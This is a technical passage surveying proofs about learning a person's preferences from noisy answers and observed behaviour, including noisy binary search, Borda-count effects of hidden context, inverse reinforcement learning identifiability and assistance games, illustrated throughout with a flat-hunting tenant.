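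*Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) reviews the literature on this game. For comparison questions about n equally likely positions, each further lie adds only about log₂ log₂ n questions. The guarantee holds wherever the lies fall, but someone must know k, the limit on the number of lies, in advance, and a fixed limit becomes less believable as the interview gets longer. A variant allows the number of lies to grow, provided it stays below a fixed share of the answers given so far.

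### Repeating each question

With an error rate of 20 per cent, the chance that all five bisection answers are right is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, give a bound on how many times is enough. Suppose a method needs at most L error-free answers, each answer is wrong independently with probability at most ν, and the learner wants every majority to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. It then suffices to ask each question r times, where r is the smallest odd number that is at least

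2 ln(L/δ) / (1 − 2ν)².

For the tenant, L = 5, δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.2. The formula gives 25.6, so 27 repeats of each question are enough, or 135 answers in all. If the error rate rises to 40 per cent, the denominator becomes one ninth as large, and each question needs 231 repeats.

These numbers are sufficient but larger than necessary, because the bound comes from a general inequality that doesn't use the exact distribution of the errors. Counting the possible outcomes directly shows that 13 repeats of each question give a 96.5 per cent chance that all five majorities are right, while 11 give only 94.3 per cent, so 65 answers would be enough. An older bound in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) is twice as loose and would require 52 repeats of each question.

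Even 65 is wasteful, because the learner puts as much effort into confirming easy answers as doubtful ones. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* presents repetition as a first attempt, then gives a better method.

### Noisy binary search

The better method never rules out a value, but keeps a probability for each one. The learner asks about the median, the price that is equally likely to be too high or too low. It then multiplies the probability of every value that agrees with the answer by 0.8 and of every value that disagrees by 0.2, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this idea to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over an unreliable channel, and cites a later proof that the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

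Suppose all values between £0 and £16 are equally likely at the start, and the tenant mistakenly says no to £8. This is the same mistake that made bisection end at £7.75.

| Question | Answer | Probability that the value is above £8 |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | No (a mistake) | 20% |
| £5 | Yes | 32% |
| £6.88 | Yes | 51% |

The next question is about £8.19. Two truthful answers have cancelled the mistake, and the search is back in the half that contains £10.70.

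Information theory sets the price of this robustness. An answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the target. At 20 per cent this is 0.278, so an unreliable answer is worth a little over a quarter of a reliable one. Choosing among 32 ranges takes five bits, and 5/0.278 is about 18 questions. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that, for large n, no method can do much better than log₂ n / I(p) questions on average, and Dereniowski and colleagues prove that their reweighting method matches this figure up to lower-order terms.

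With only 32 ranges, those lower-order terms matter. Dereniowski and colleagues give an explicit bound for a slightly easier game, in which the person can also reply that the value lies exactly where the question points. Their method needs at most (log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 1)/I(p) questions on average when all n positions are equally likely. For the tenant at 95 per cent confidence, this bound is about 37 questions, little more than half of the 65 that majority voting needs.

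The proofs are easy to get wrong because each question depends on the earlier answers. Dereniowski and colleagues found a gap in a well-known argument from 2008. It assumed that the answers to a group of questions selected by position were independent, even though errors in earlier answers helped determine where the later questions fell.

### The preference with the fewest disagreements

Noisy binary search works only when a single number is unknown. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert's Theorem 1 covers preferences of unknown shape but assumes error-free answers. They have two further theorems for people who make mistakes. Because there may be no candidate preference that fits every answer, their learner chooses the one that contradicts the fewest answers. They call this the *Kemeny-minimising estimator*, after a standard measure of the distance between rankings.

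Suppose the tenant says yes to £4, £6, £9 and £10 and no to £8, £11 and £12. No single figure fits all seven answers. A figure between £10 and £11 contradicts only the answer about £8, and one between £6 and £8 contradicts the answers about £9 and £10. The estimator therefore picks the range from £10 to £11, and this requires no information about how often the tenant answers wrongly.

Chambers and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that this estimator is consistent. As before, the class of candidates must be closed and its members locally strict. The learner now draws pairs of options at random, from a distribution that reaches every part of the set of options and almost never produces an exact tie. The only condition on the errors is that whenever the person strictly prefers x to y, they choose x with probability above one half. That probability can vary from pair to pair.

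The proof compares the person's true preference with a rival preference. Where the two agree, each answer supports or contradicts both equally. Local strictness ensures that random questions keep reaching pairs on which they disagree, and on those pairs the person's answer matches the true preference more often than not. In the long run, the answers therefore contradict the rival more often than the true preference. The class must be closed because, for any finite list of answers, a rich enough class contains a preference that fits the list perfectly, mistakes included, so a learner could treat the mistakes as real preferences.

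Theorem 3 adds a rate. Let r(η) be the smallest advantage that the truth can have over any rival at least η away from it, measured as the difference in the share of answers they are expected to match. To get within η of the truth with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at most on the order of

(1/r(η)²) ln(1/δ)

answers. This holds if the class has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of questions that its members can answer in every possible combination. The tenant's class has dimension one, since nobody with a single cut-off says no to £6 and yes to £9.

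For the tenant, a rival that is 25p out disagrees with the truth on 1/64 of the prices between £0 and £16. At a 20 per cent error rate, the truth matches 80 per cent of the answers at those prices and the rival matches the other 20 per cent, so r is 0.6/64, or about 0.009. With the unknown constant set to one, the bound is about 34,000 answers. This simple case probably needs far fewer, because the theorem covers every class of finite dimension. But the contrast with 37 chosen questions shows how much less efficient random questions are.

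The guarantee weakens quickly as preferences get more complicated. For expected-utility preferences over d prizes, Chambers and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct answer exceeds one half by at least a constant times the kth power of the utility gap. The bound grows as (1/η)^(8(d−1)+4k). With three prizes and k = 1, which allows answers to approach a coin toss near a tie, halving the error η multiplies the bound by about a million. If the error rate in the answers stays below one half by a fixed amount even near ties, k is 0 and the factor is about 65,000. These bounds are also upper limits, but they are too large to use in planning an interview.

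*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) combines the same idea with questions chosen by the learner. The learner draws several thousand possible weight vectors and counts how many mistakes the person would have made if each vector were the true one. It keeps every vector whose count is within κ of the lowest, then asks about two options that different remaining vectors rank first. It stops when all the remaining vectors rank the same option first.

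Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent and the learner has asked ten questions on which a false vector and the true one disagree. On average, the false vector will have made eight more mistakes than the true one, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so with κ = 2 the learner is very unlikely to keep it. Escamocher and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation tends to zero as κ grows. This holds even if the error rate varies by question, as long as it stays below some fixed level under one half. The proof assumes that one of the sampled vectors answers every question as the true one would, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

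In their simulations with a 10 per cent error rate and 1,000 options, this learner found the best option at least 97 per cent of the time. A minimax-regret learner, which treats every answer as a hard constraint, found it between 28 and 60 per cent of the time. With κ still at 2, the first learner's accuracy fell to 94 per cent at an error rate of 20 per cent and to 88 per cent at 25 per cent.

### What the frequency of errors reveals

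So far errors have only cost the learner questions. Under logit choice they also carry information that perfect answers lack. The probability of choosing a over b is

P(a over b) = e^(βu(a)) / (e^(βu(a)) + e^(βu(b))).

Dividing by the probability of the opposite choice gives odds of e^(β(u(a) − u(b))), and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(a over b) / P(b over a)] = β(u(a) − u(b)).

So the log-odds of picking one option over another are proportional to the difference in their utilities. A learner can use how often the person picks a over b, and b over c, to calculate the ratio of the two differences.

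Error-free choices between flats A, B and C can't distinguish the tenant with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 from a second tenant with the squares of these, 1, 0.49 and 0. If the tenants make random errors, however, their error rates differ. With β = 4, the first tenant picks A over B 77 per cent of the time and B over C 94 per cent of the time, while the second does so about 88 per cent of the time in both cases.

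The scale of utility remains unknown, because the log-odds depend only on the product of β and the utility gap. A third tenant with utilities of 15, 12 and 5 and a β of 0.4 produces the same frequencies as the first. The learner therefore can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. This matters when the learner weighs one person's preferences against another's, but not when it decides for one person whose β is constant.

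Logit answers get less reliable as the search closes in on the tenant's figure. With β = 0.5, all five bisection answers are correct only 9 per cent of the time, and the last two, at £11 and £10.50, are the least reliable. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies searches in which the chance of a yes varies by question but always moves in one direction along the range. If the probabilities on either side of the target differ from one half by a small ε, each answer gives information proportional to only ε².

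The number of answers needed to reach an error of ε therefore grows as log(1/ε) at a fixed error rate, but as 1/ε² under logit choice with a known β. At a fixed error rate, halving the error takes about four more answers (one bit divided by 0.278). Under logit choice, n questions near the tenant's figure give a standard error of about 2/(β√n) pounds, so reaching 25p takes 256 answers and reaching 12.5p takes 1,024.

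Inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies also depends on the formula being right. Suppose the first tenant errs 20 per cent of the time on every question. The tenant then picks A over B as often as B over C, so a logit learner estimates that the two gaps are the same size, although one is more than twice the other. A third comparison would expose the error. Log-odds add up under logit choice, so the formula predicts that the tenant will pick A over C 94 per cent of the time, but the actual rate is 80 per cent. Few learners would detect this without a specific check, because fitting the logit formula produces a score for every option whether or not the formula holds.

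Imperfect choices can help a learner even when it ignores how often people make them. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator who recommends actions to several people whose choices affect one another, such as drivers choosing routes, and sees whether they comply. Under *best response*, each person takes the action that is best for them given what the recommendation implies about the others. Under *quantal response*, a person may take any action at least as good as the recommended one, and the probability of taking an action rises exponentially with its gain over the recommended one.

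Alanqary and colleagues prove that quantal responses identify each person's utilities up to a positive scale factor and an added amount that doesn't depend on that person's own action. This holds for almost all games in which no action is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. To show that best responses identify less, they construct two games with different utilities but the same best actions under every possible recommendation.

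A person who always best-responds reveals only the top of their ranking. Quantal responses reveal every action that beats the recommended one, so the moderator can compare any two actions. By varying what the recommendation implies about the other players, the moderator can find the point where one action stops beating another. Such points give the ratios between the person's gains and losses. The number of recommendations needed grows only with log(1/ε).

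The proof uses only which deviations ever occur, not how often, because the moderator doesn't know β. People in this model also never deviate to something worse than the recommendation. The result therefore shows that varied choices are more informative than optimal ones, but not quite that mistakes are more informative.

### Errors that survive repetition

Majority voting and noisy binary search assume that repeating a question gives the person a new chance to answer correctly. If the tenant misreads "£80 more a month" as "£80 more a week", all 27 repeats may produce the same wrong answer. Teh and Goldberg say that their bound doesn't cover arbitrary or correlated errors near the person's threshold, or strategic answers.

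Chambers and colleagues avoid this difficulty because a learner that draws pairs at random almost never asks the same question twice. They need errors on different pairs to be independent. An assistant could similarly vary the rents and commutes in its questions instead of repeating one question word for word. This helps if the tenant misjudges particular pairs of flats, but not if the tenant misreads every rent the same way.

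Majority voting still works when error rates vary by question, as long as each rate is below one half. If the tenant answers a question wrongly 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 27 repeats is right only about one time in seven, and more repeats make things worse. An error that favours the wrong answer is a systematic bias, which needs a different kind of proof.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines how far repeated questions can diagnose the problem. It considers a group of people who each answer a question once, anonymously, and must pick one of two options. At least three situations could explain an even split in their answers.

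| Situation | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Half firmly prefer each option | 50% | Never | Never |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | Always |

Requiring each person to answer once can't separate these cases, however many people take part. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same people twice reveals how much of the disagreement is stable, and that letting people decline reveals how many have no preference. Both are needed to separate the cases fully. Stable disagreement equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person's answer changes when they are asked again.

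A learner with one principal can use only repeated answers and the option to decline. These can show that the person wavers or doesn't care, but they can't separate a stable mistake from a real preference, since both produce the same answer every time. The proof also assumes that the two answers are independent once the person's type is fixed. If someone answers at random, then remembers that answer and repeats it, it will look like a firm preference.

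### Hidden context and the Borda count

A person can also give different answers to the same question without making any mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the learner's data. The paper is mainly about training chatbots on comparisons pooled from many people, where the hidden context is who answered. Hidden context could also be one person's mood or the day of the week.

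They proved that a learner that fits the logit formula to such data ranks the options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins against the others. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its central equation back to the mathematician Zermelo. Let r be the learned scores and σ the logit curve, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the best fit, a small change to the score of option a can't improve matters, which requires

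average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a over b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the scores predict for a, and it rises whenever r(a) rises. So the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

Suppose the tenant goes to the office on 60 per cent of days and works from home on the rest. Each day, the tenant truly prefers whatever suits that day. The assistant doesn't know which kind of day it is.

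| Flat | Value on an office day | Value on a home day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the office | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Quiet | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Suburban | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

The quiet flat is clearly the best one to live in. If the assistant asks only about the near flat and the quiet flat, the person picks the near flat 60 per cent of the time, so it gets the higher score. More data won't correct this, because 60 per cent is the true frequency.

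Suppose the assistant now asks about all three pairs equally often. The near flat beats the suburban one 60 per cent of the time, and the quiet flat always does. The average win rates are 60 per cent for the near flat, 70 per cent for the quiet flat and 20 per cent for the suburban flat. The fitted scores are about 1.2, 1.5 and 0, so adding a flat that the tenant would never rent has switched the recommendation from the near flat to the quiet one. Halpern and colleagues discuss the same sensitivity for near-duplicates, where adding several versions of one option can change the scores of the others.

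Majority voting, the standard correction for random errors, makes the ranking worse here. If the assistant repeats each question over many days and keeps only the majority answers, the near flat wins both of its contests and comes first again. Halpern and colleagues note that many language model developers also reduce people's answers to majority labels before fitting a score. This replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

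Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with hidden context, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden variation is independent across options, has the same distribution for each, and meets a mild further condition. Ordinary slips of judgement may come close to meeting these conditions. The tenant's day-to-day variation isn't independent across flats, because the same change of circumstances lowers the value of one flat and raises that of another.

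They also prove that no deterministic method that sees only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility when context is hidden, even with unlimited data. Recording the kind of day would give the assistant one ranking for home days and another for office days, but error-free rankings don't show that the quiet flat is ten points better on a home day and only one point worse on an office day.

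Random error could supply that missing information, and later work on groups measures how much it helps. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest available average utility to the average utility of the option a method picks. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each person answers by logit choice, with utilities on a fixed scale. It shows that the loss persists even with infinitely many comparisons and that, for large β, the Borda count cannot guarantee a distortion below about β. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves a nearly matching upper bound of β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), improving on an earlier bound that grew with β².

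At β = 2 this limit is about 2.6, and at β = 10 it is about 10. A higher β means fewer mistakes, so the guarantee gets worse as people answer more reliably. *Distortion of AI Alignment* finds that another voting rule, maximal lotteries, halves this limit, and that no rule can guarantee a lower one when there are many options and each person answers only one question.

A learner can at least detect that the answers depend on something it can't observe, though not what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible utilities to each option instead of a single score, and measure how much of the variation the observed features explain. A drop in this share is evidence of a hidden factor. They tested the method on a public set of chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the explained share was 0.89 for the helpfulness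 comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but it fell to 0.53 when they combined the two without labels.

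## Proofs for goals inferred from observed behaviour

A learner can also watch a person without asking anything. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a person's reward function from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists study nearly the same problem under another name. Economists want the reward function because people may behave differently when their circumstances change. Records of the cars Danes buy under one of the world's highest car taxes don't show what they would buy if the tax fell, but an estimate of what they want from a car might. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

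The proofs below assume that the learner knows the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Inferring the reward function is much harder without that knowledge.

### What behaviour reveals

In each state, the person takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The *long-run value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

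Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. If the person follows logit choice over long-run values, then for any two actions a and b in the same state

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

A learner that knows β and watches for long enough can therefore find every difference in long-run value between actions in the same state. But adding ten points to the value of every action in a state would change neither the differences nor the behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't show how much better one state is than another.

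Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many unknowns remain in the reward function once behaviour is known. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. They also prove that, for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. Their model includes a term that rewards the person for varying their actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds the same ambiguity with and without this term.

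### Two reward functions for one tenant

Suppose a tenant can live in a flat near work or a flat far from it. Each year the tenant either stays or moves to the other flat for the following year. A year in the near flat is worth 5 points, a year in the far flat is worth 4, and a move subtracts 3 points. The discount factor is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The long-run values assume that the tenant makes the best choices afterwards.

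| State and action | True reward | Long-run value | Alternative reward | Long-run value | Probability under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near flat, stay | 5 | 50 | 4 | 40 | 96% |
| Near flat, move | 2 | 43.4 | −8 | 33.4 | 4% |
| Far flat, stay | 4 | 45.4 | 4 | 45.4 | 43% |
| Far flat, move | 1 | 46 | 10 | 46 | 57% |

The two reward functions describe very different preferences. Under the first, the tenant likes the near flat better and dislikes moving. Under the second, the tenant is equally happy staying in either flat, but loves moving into the near one and hates moving out of it. The tenant behaves identically under both, because the second function lowers the long-run values of both options in the near flat by 10 points.

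This is an example of *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 10 for the near flat and 0 for the far one. Moving into the near flat earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. A year later the tenant loses 10 points for being there, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Over an endless sequence of years, only a deduction for the starting state remains, which the tenant can no longer change.

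A tenant who never made mistakes would reveal even less. The assistant would see them always stay in the near flat and always leave the far one, but not how strongly they preferred either choice. Cao and colleagues point out that a learner could explain such behaviour by giving the observed action in each state any positive reward and every other action zero.

Many learners settle the question with an unstated assumption. Cao and colleagues show that a popular family of methods, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in effect treats every state as equally valuable, which amounts to assuming that the person is short-sighted. Such a method would treat this tenant's move into the near flat as enjoyable in itself, when the tenant puts up with it for the sake of later years.

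### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in that case, all the reward functions that fit a person's logit behaviour rank every possible way of acting in the same order. An assistant that took over the tenant's housing decisions would therefore do equally well with either column of rewards.

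Now suppose the near flat becomes available for only one year at a time, after which the landlord moves the tenant back to the far flat free of charge. The tenant's best plan is to stay in the far flat, for 4 points a year. Under the alternative rewards, each move into the near flat is worth 10 points and the year spent there is worth 4, so an assistant using those rewards moves the tenant every other year. The tenant actually gets 1 point and 5 points in alternate years, an average of 3.

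The assistant could avoid this mistake by letting rewards depend on where the tenant ends up as well as on the action. Returning to the far flat would then have its own deduction, and potential shaping would leave the best decisions unchanged. But the assistant would face the problem that Skalse and colleagues identified, because any reward for being sent back after choosing to stay would fit the old behaviour.

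A change in the discount factor can be just as damaging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a reward function learned at one discount factor may be as wrong as possible at another, however close the two are, unless the person's actions have no effect on what happens next. Even a small change can cause a large error because the potentials can be any size. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the bonus for entering a state and the later deduction no longer cancel exactly. The mismatch is 0.1 points for a potential of 10 and 100 points for a potential of 10,000.

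### Watching in several environments

Watching the same person in more than one environment resolves some of the ambiguity about their goals. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an experimental psychologist who can rebuild a maze to learn what motivates a mouse. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity, such as the unknown scale of the rewards or an added constant, always remains but is mostly harmless. *Experimental* ambiguity remains only because the learner hasn't yet observed behaviour in the right environment.

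Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose any dynamics can remove all experimental ambiguity with a number of environments that grows only logarithmically. The learner can use this control to build lotteries, which helps explain why so few environments are needed. Suppose the mouse likes cheese best and an empty corner least, and the psychologist wants to know where water falls between them. One path leads to water, and the other leads to cheese with probability p and to the empty corner otherwise. The mouse's choice shows whether water is worth more or less than p, on a scale where the corner is 0 and cheese is 1. Each new maze can halve the range of possible values for water if the psychologist sets p at the midpoint of that range.

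Observers rarely have this much control over a person's surroundings. Amin and Singh show that when a learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, always choosing the most informative one next is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy. Their proofs assume that the agent acts optimally. Like Chambers and colleagues, they have to exclude total indifference, because it fits any behaviour.

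Cao and colleagues need only two environments, which can differ in their dynamics or their discount factor, if the person follows logit choice. A discount factor can reflect the chance that an arrangement ends. Suppose the tenant's job has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, which gives the factor of 0.9, and the tenant then takes a job with a 50 per cent chance, which gives 0.5. Under the true rewards, a tenant in the far flat now stays 73 per cent of the time, because the move may not pay off before the job ends. Under the alternative rewards, which no observation could distinguish from the true ones in the first job, the tenant would move 82 per cent of the time.

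*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general reason. An alternative reward function remains possible only if one set of potentials produces it in the first environment and another set produces it in the second. In the tenant's case, let x be the near flat's potential minus the far flat's in the first environment, and y the same difference in the second. For every action, the two sets of potentials must change the reward by the same amount. Comparing a stay with a move from the same flat gives 0.9x = 0.5y. Comparing two actions that start in different flats but end in the same one gives x = y. Both equations hold only if x and y are zero, so the reward is known up to a constant.

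| | Behaviour | Reward depends on | Environments needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Optimal | State | A logarithmic number, chosen by the learner | Scale and a constant |
| Cao and colleagues | Logit, with known β | State and action | Two that differ enough | A constant |

The condition that the two environments "differ enough" is hard to check in the form that Cao and colleagues give it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. They combine the dynamics and discount factors of both environments into a matrix with two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (the number of linearly independent columns) is one less than its total number of columns.

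Even a pair that passes this test may be of little practical use. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the tenant's two equations become 0.9x = 0.89y and x = y. They still have only one solution, but a small error in the measured frequencies shifts that solution at least 40 times as far as it would with factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Cao and colleagues warn that real data always contain such errors.

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing a person in any number of environments cannot identify the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state. The tenant's housing decisions don't change the weather, so they can't reveal whether the tenant loves or hates warm years. This doesn't matter for an assistant that only chooses between flats in the same city, but it would matter a great deal if the assistant could also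 choose the city.

A learner doesn't always need to know the full reward function to act well. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward function that fits behaviour in two environments leads to the best behaviour in a third, even though several such functions remain possible.

### People who are still finding out what they like

So far we have assumed that the person knows their own preferences. But someone who has just moved to a new flat may not know whether they prefer to cycle to work, take the bus or take the train, and may spend several weeks trying all three. An observer who treats those early trips as the choices of someone who already knows what they prefer will misread them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences. The person experiences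 the reward of each action, but the observer sees only the actions.

The weaker assumption is that the person has *vanishing regret*, meaning that their average daily loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The person can learn by almost any method, as long as it works in the end.

To find the best action for such a person, the observer can simply predict that it is the one they took yesterday. If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, an assistant that follows this rule loses at most one point more in total than the person did. For example, if the tenant lost 30 points by experimenting over 1,000 days, the assistant would lose at most 31, or about 0.03 points a day. When there are several states, the assistant repeats the last action it saw in each one, and the extra loss is at most one point per state.

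But the observer can't recover the full reward. Suppose the tenant cycles every day from the start. Cycling may be worth 1 point and the other two options nothing, or all three may be worth a third of a point each. The tenant behaves identically and has no regret in either case. The straight-line distance between the two reward functions is 0.82, so no estimate can be closer than 0.41 to both. Further observation doesn't reduce this error, because a person who quickly settles on the best option leaves no evidence about how the others compare.

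Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for people whose behaviour approaches logit choice. At any time, such a person follows logit choice with their current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates converge to the truth. The person therefore keeps taking the worse options occasionally, and the observer can use how often they do so. It calculates the share of days on which the person has taken each action and sets

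estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (ln share of a − average of ln share over all actions).

Suppose the tenant has cycled on 60 per cent of days, taken the bus on 30 per cent and taken the train on 10 per cent, and β is 1. The formula gives values of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96 respectively. The early experiments distort the percentages, but they make up less and less of the record over time. If the tenant's total estimation error over T days grows in proportion to √T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, in proportion to √(T log T), so the observer's average error per day tends to zero.

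The proof requires the observer to know β and to have seen every action at least once. The bound is also inversely proportional to the share of the rarest action, so an option that the person takes once a year slows the whole inference. With several states, the method recovers only the long-run values of actions relative to the average in each state. It doesn't recover the reward function, so the problem with the two flats remains.

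Two conjectures are still open, both about the divergence between the logit behaviour implied by the observer's estimate and the behaviour implied by the true reward.

- For a single state, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total divergence below the order of β√(kT), where k is the number of actions.
- For several states, they conjecture a bound of the order of β√T multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

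If either conjecture is true, the observer's decisions will also be good in that setting. In the single-state case, the result about rewards already gives some assurance about decisions, because relying on an estimate that is within e of every reward loses at most 2e of reward per choice. But that assurance weakens when some action is rare, whereas the conjectured bounds don't depend on the rarest action. It's also unknown whether the existing bounds are tight, whether they extend to rewards that vary at random, and how much an observer would gain from acting through the person as well as watching.

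### Assistance games

All these observers are passive, and the people they watch behave as if nobody were watching. An *assistance game* drops both assumptions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea, using its title as the name. A person and a machine act in the same environment, and both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

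The machine aims to satisfy the person's desires, not to adopt them as its own. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, its goal is for the person to have coffee, not to drink any itself. Both players gain when the machine learns what the person wants, so the person has an incentive to teach and the machine to learn, and nobody has to program either incentive separately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine observes this choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

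If θ is 0.49, the person likes staples slightly better and, ignoring the machine, makes two staples. The machine infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, a machine that interprets this as a signal makes 50 of each.

| Person's approach | Person makes | Value | Machine makes | Value | Total |
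|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert performance | 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| Teaching | 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 points to gain 4.10. In general, making two staples earns a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each earns 51. These totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry the other boundary is 51/92. A person who teaches therefore makes one of each whenever θ lies between these values, while an expert does so only if θ is exactly 0.5.

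People who know a machine is learning from them therefore have good reason not to behave as the experts that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations of a robot on a grid. The simulated expert went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned about little else. The simulated teacher visited both valuable areas, and the robot then made better decisions.

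The original formulation was hard to compute for more than a few possible rewards. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows everything the machine has to learn. Their method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational. It made larger games possible to solve, and teaching emerged in those games.

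*One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, proves a limit on what a passive observer can infer about a person's goal, however rational the person is. If two goals call for the same first step, even a perfect expert's first step can't show which one they are pursuing. Lazarski then proves that in games that meet certain structural conditions, a single action can reveal the goal completely if the person chooses it to be informative and the machine interprets it that way. One condition is that the person has at least as many distinguishable actions as there are possible goals.

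Teaching works only if both sides use the same code. In the office supplies game, the two players could reverse the natural code, so that the person makes two paperclips to request staples and two staples to request paperclips. If both follow this reversed code, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A person who cares only about staples then gets 90 points, compared with 92 under the natural code. But if the person uses the natural code and the machine uses the reversed one, the same person makes two staples, receives 90 paperclips and gets 2 points.

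Hadfield-Menell proves a similar result for a person who is still learning which option is best and whose actions guide what a machine tries next. If the person chooses these actions only to send the machine messages, the pair can learn as fast as is theoretically possible. But if the machine decodes the messages differently from how the person encodes them, performance can be arbitrarily poor.

### What convergence in an assistance game guarantees

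The calculations above assume that the players agree on their strategies beforehand. Another proof covers players who must adapt to each other over time. Only the person sees the rewards. The machine starts with a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one, and it acts by *Thompson sampling*. This means it draws a hypothesis at random, according to the hypothesis's current probability, and acts as if it were true. Under two main assumptions, the players converge to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own.

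The first assumption is that the person's behaviour becomes close to optimal in the long run, in every environment from a very large class. This is a strong assumption to make about someone who needs a machine's help. It is less demanding if the machine helps the person improve, or if the machine's behaviour stabilises so that the person can learn to use it by trial and error.

The second assumption, *teachability*, is that whenever the machine keeps misjudging how good some way of acting is for the person, the person has some way to correct the machine and keeps losing a noticeable amount by not using it.

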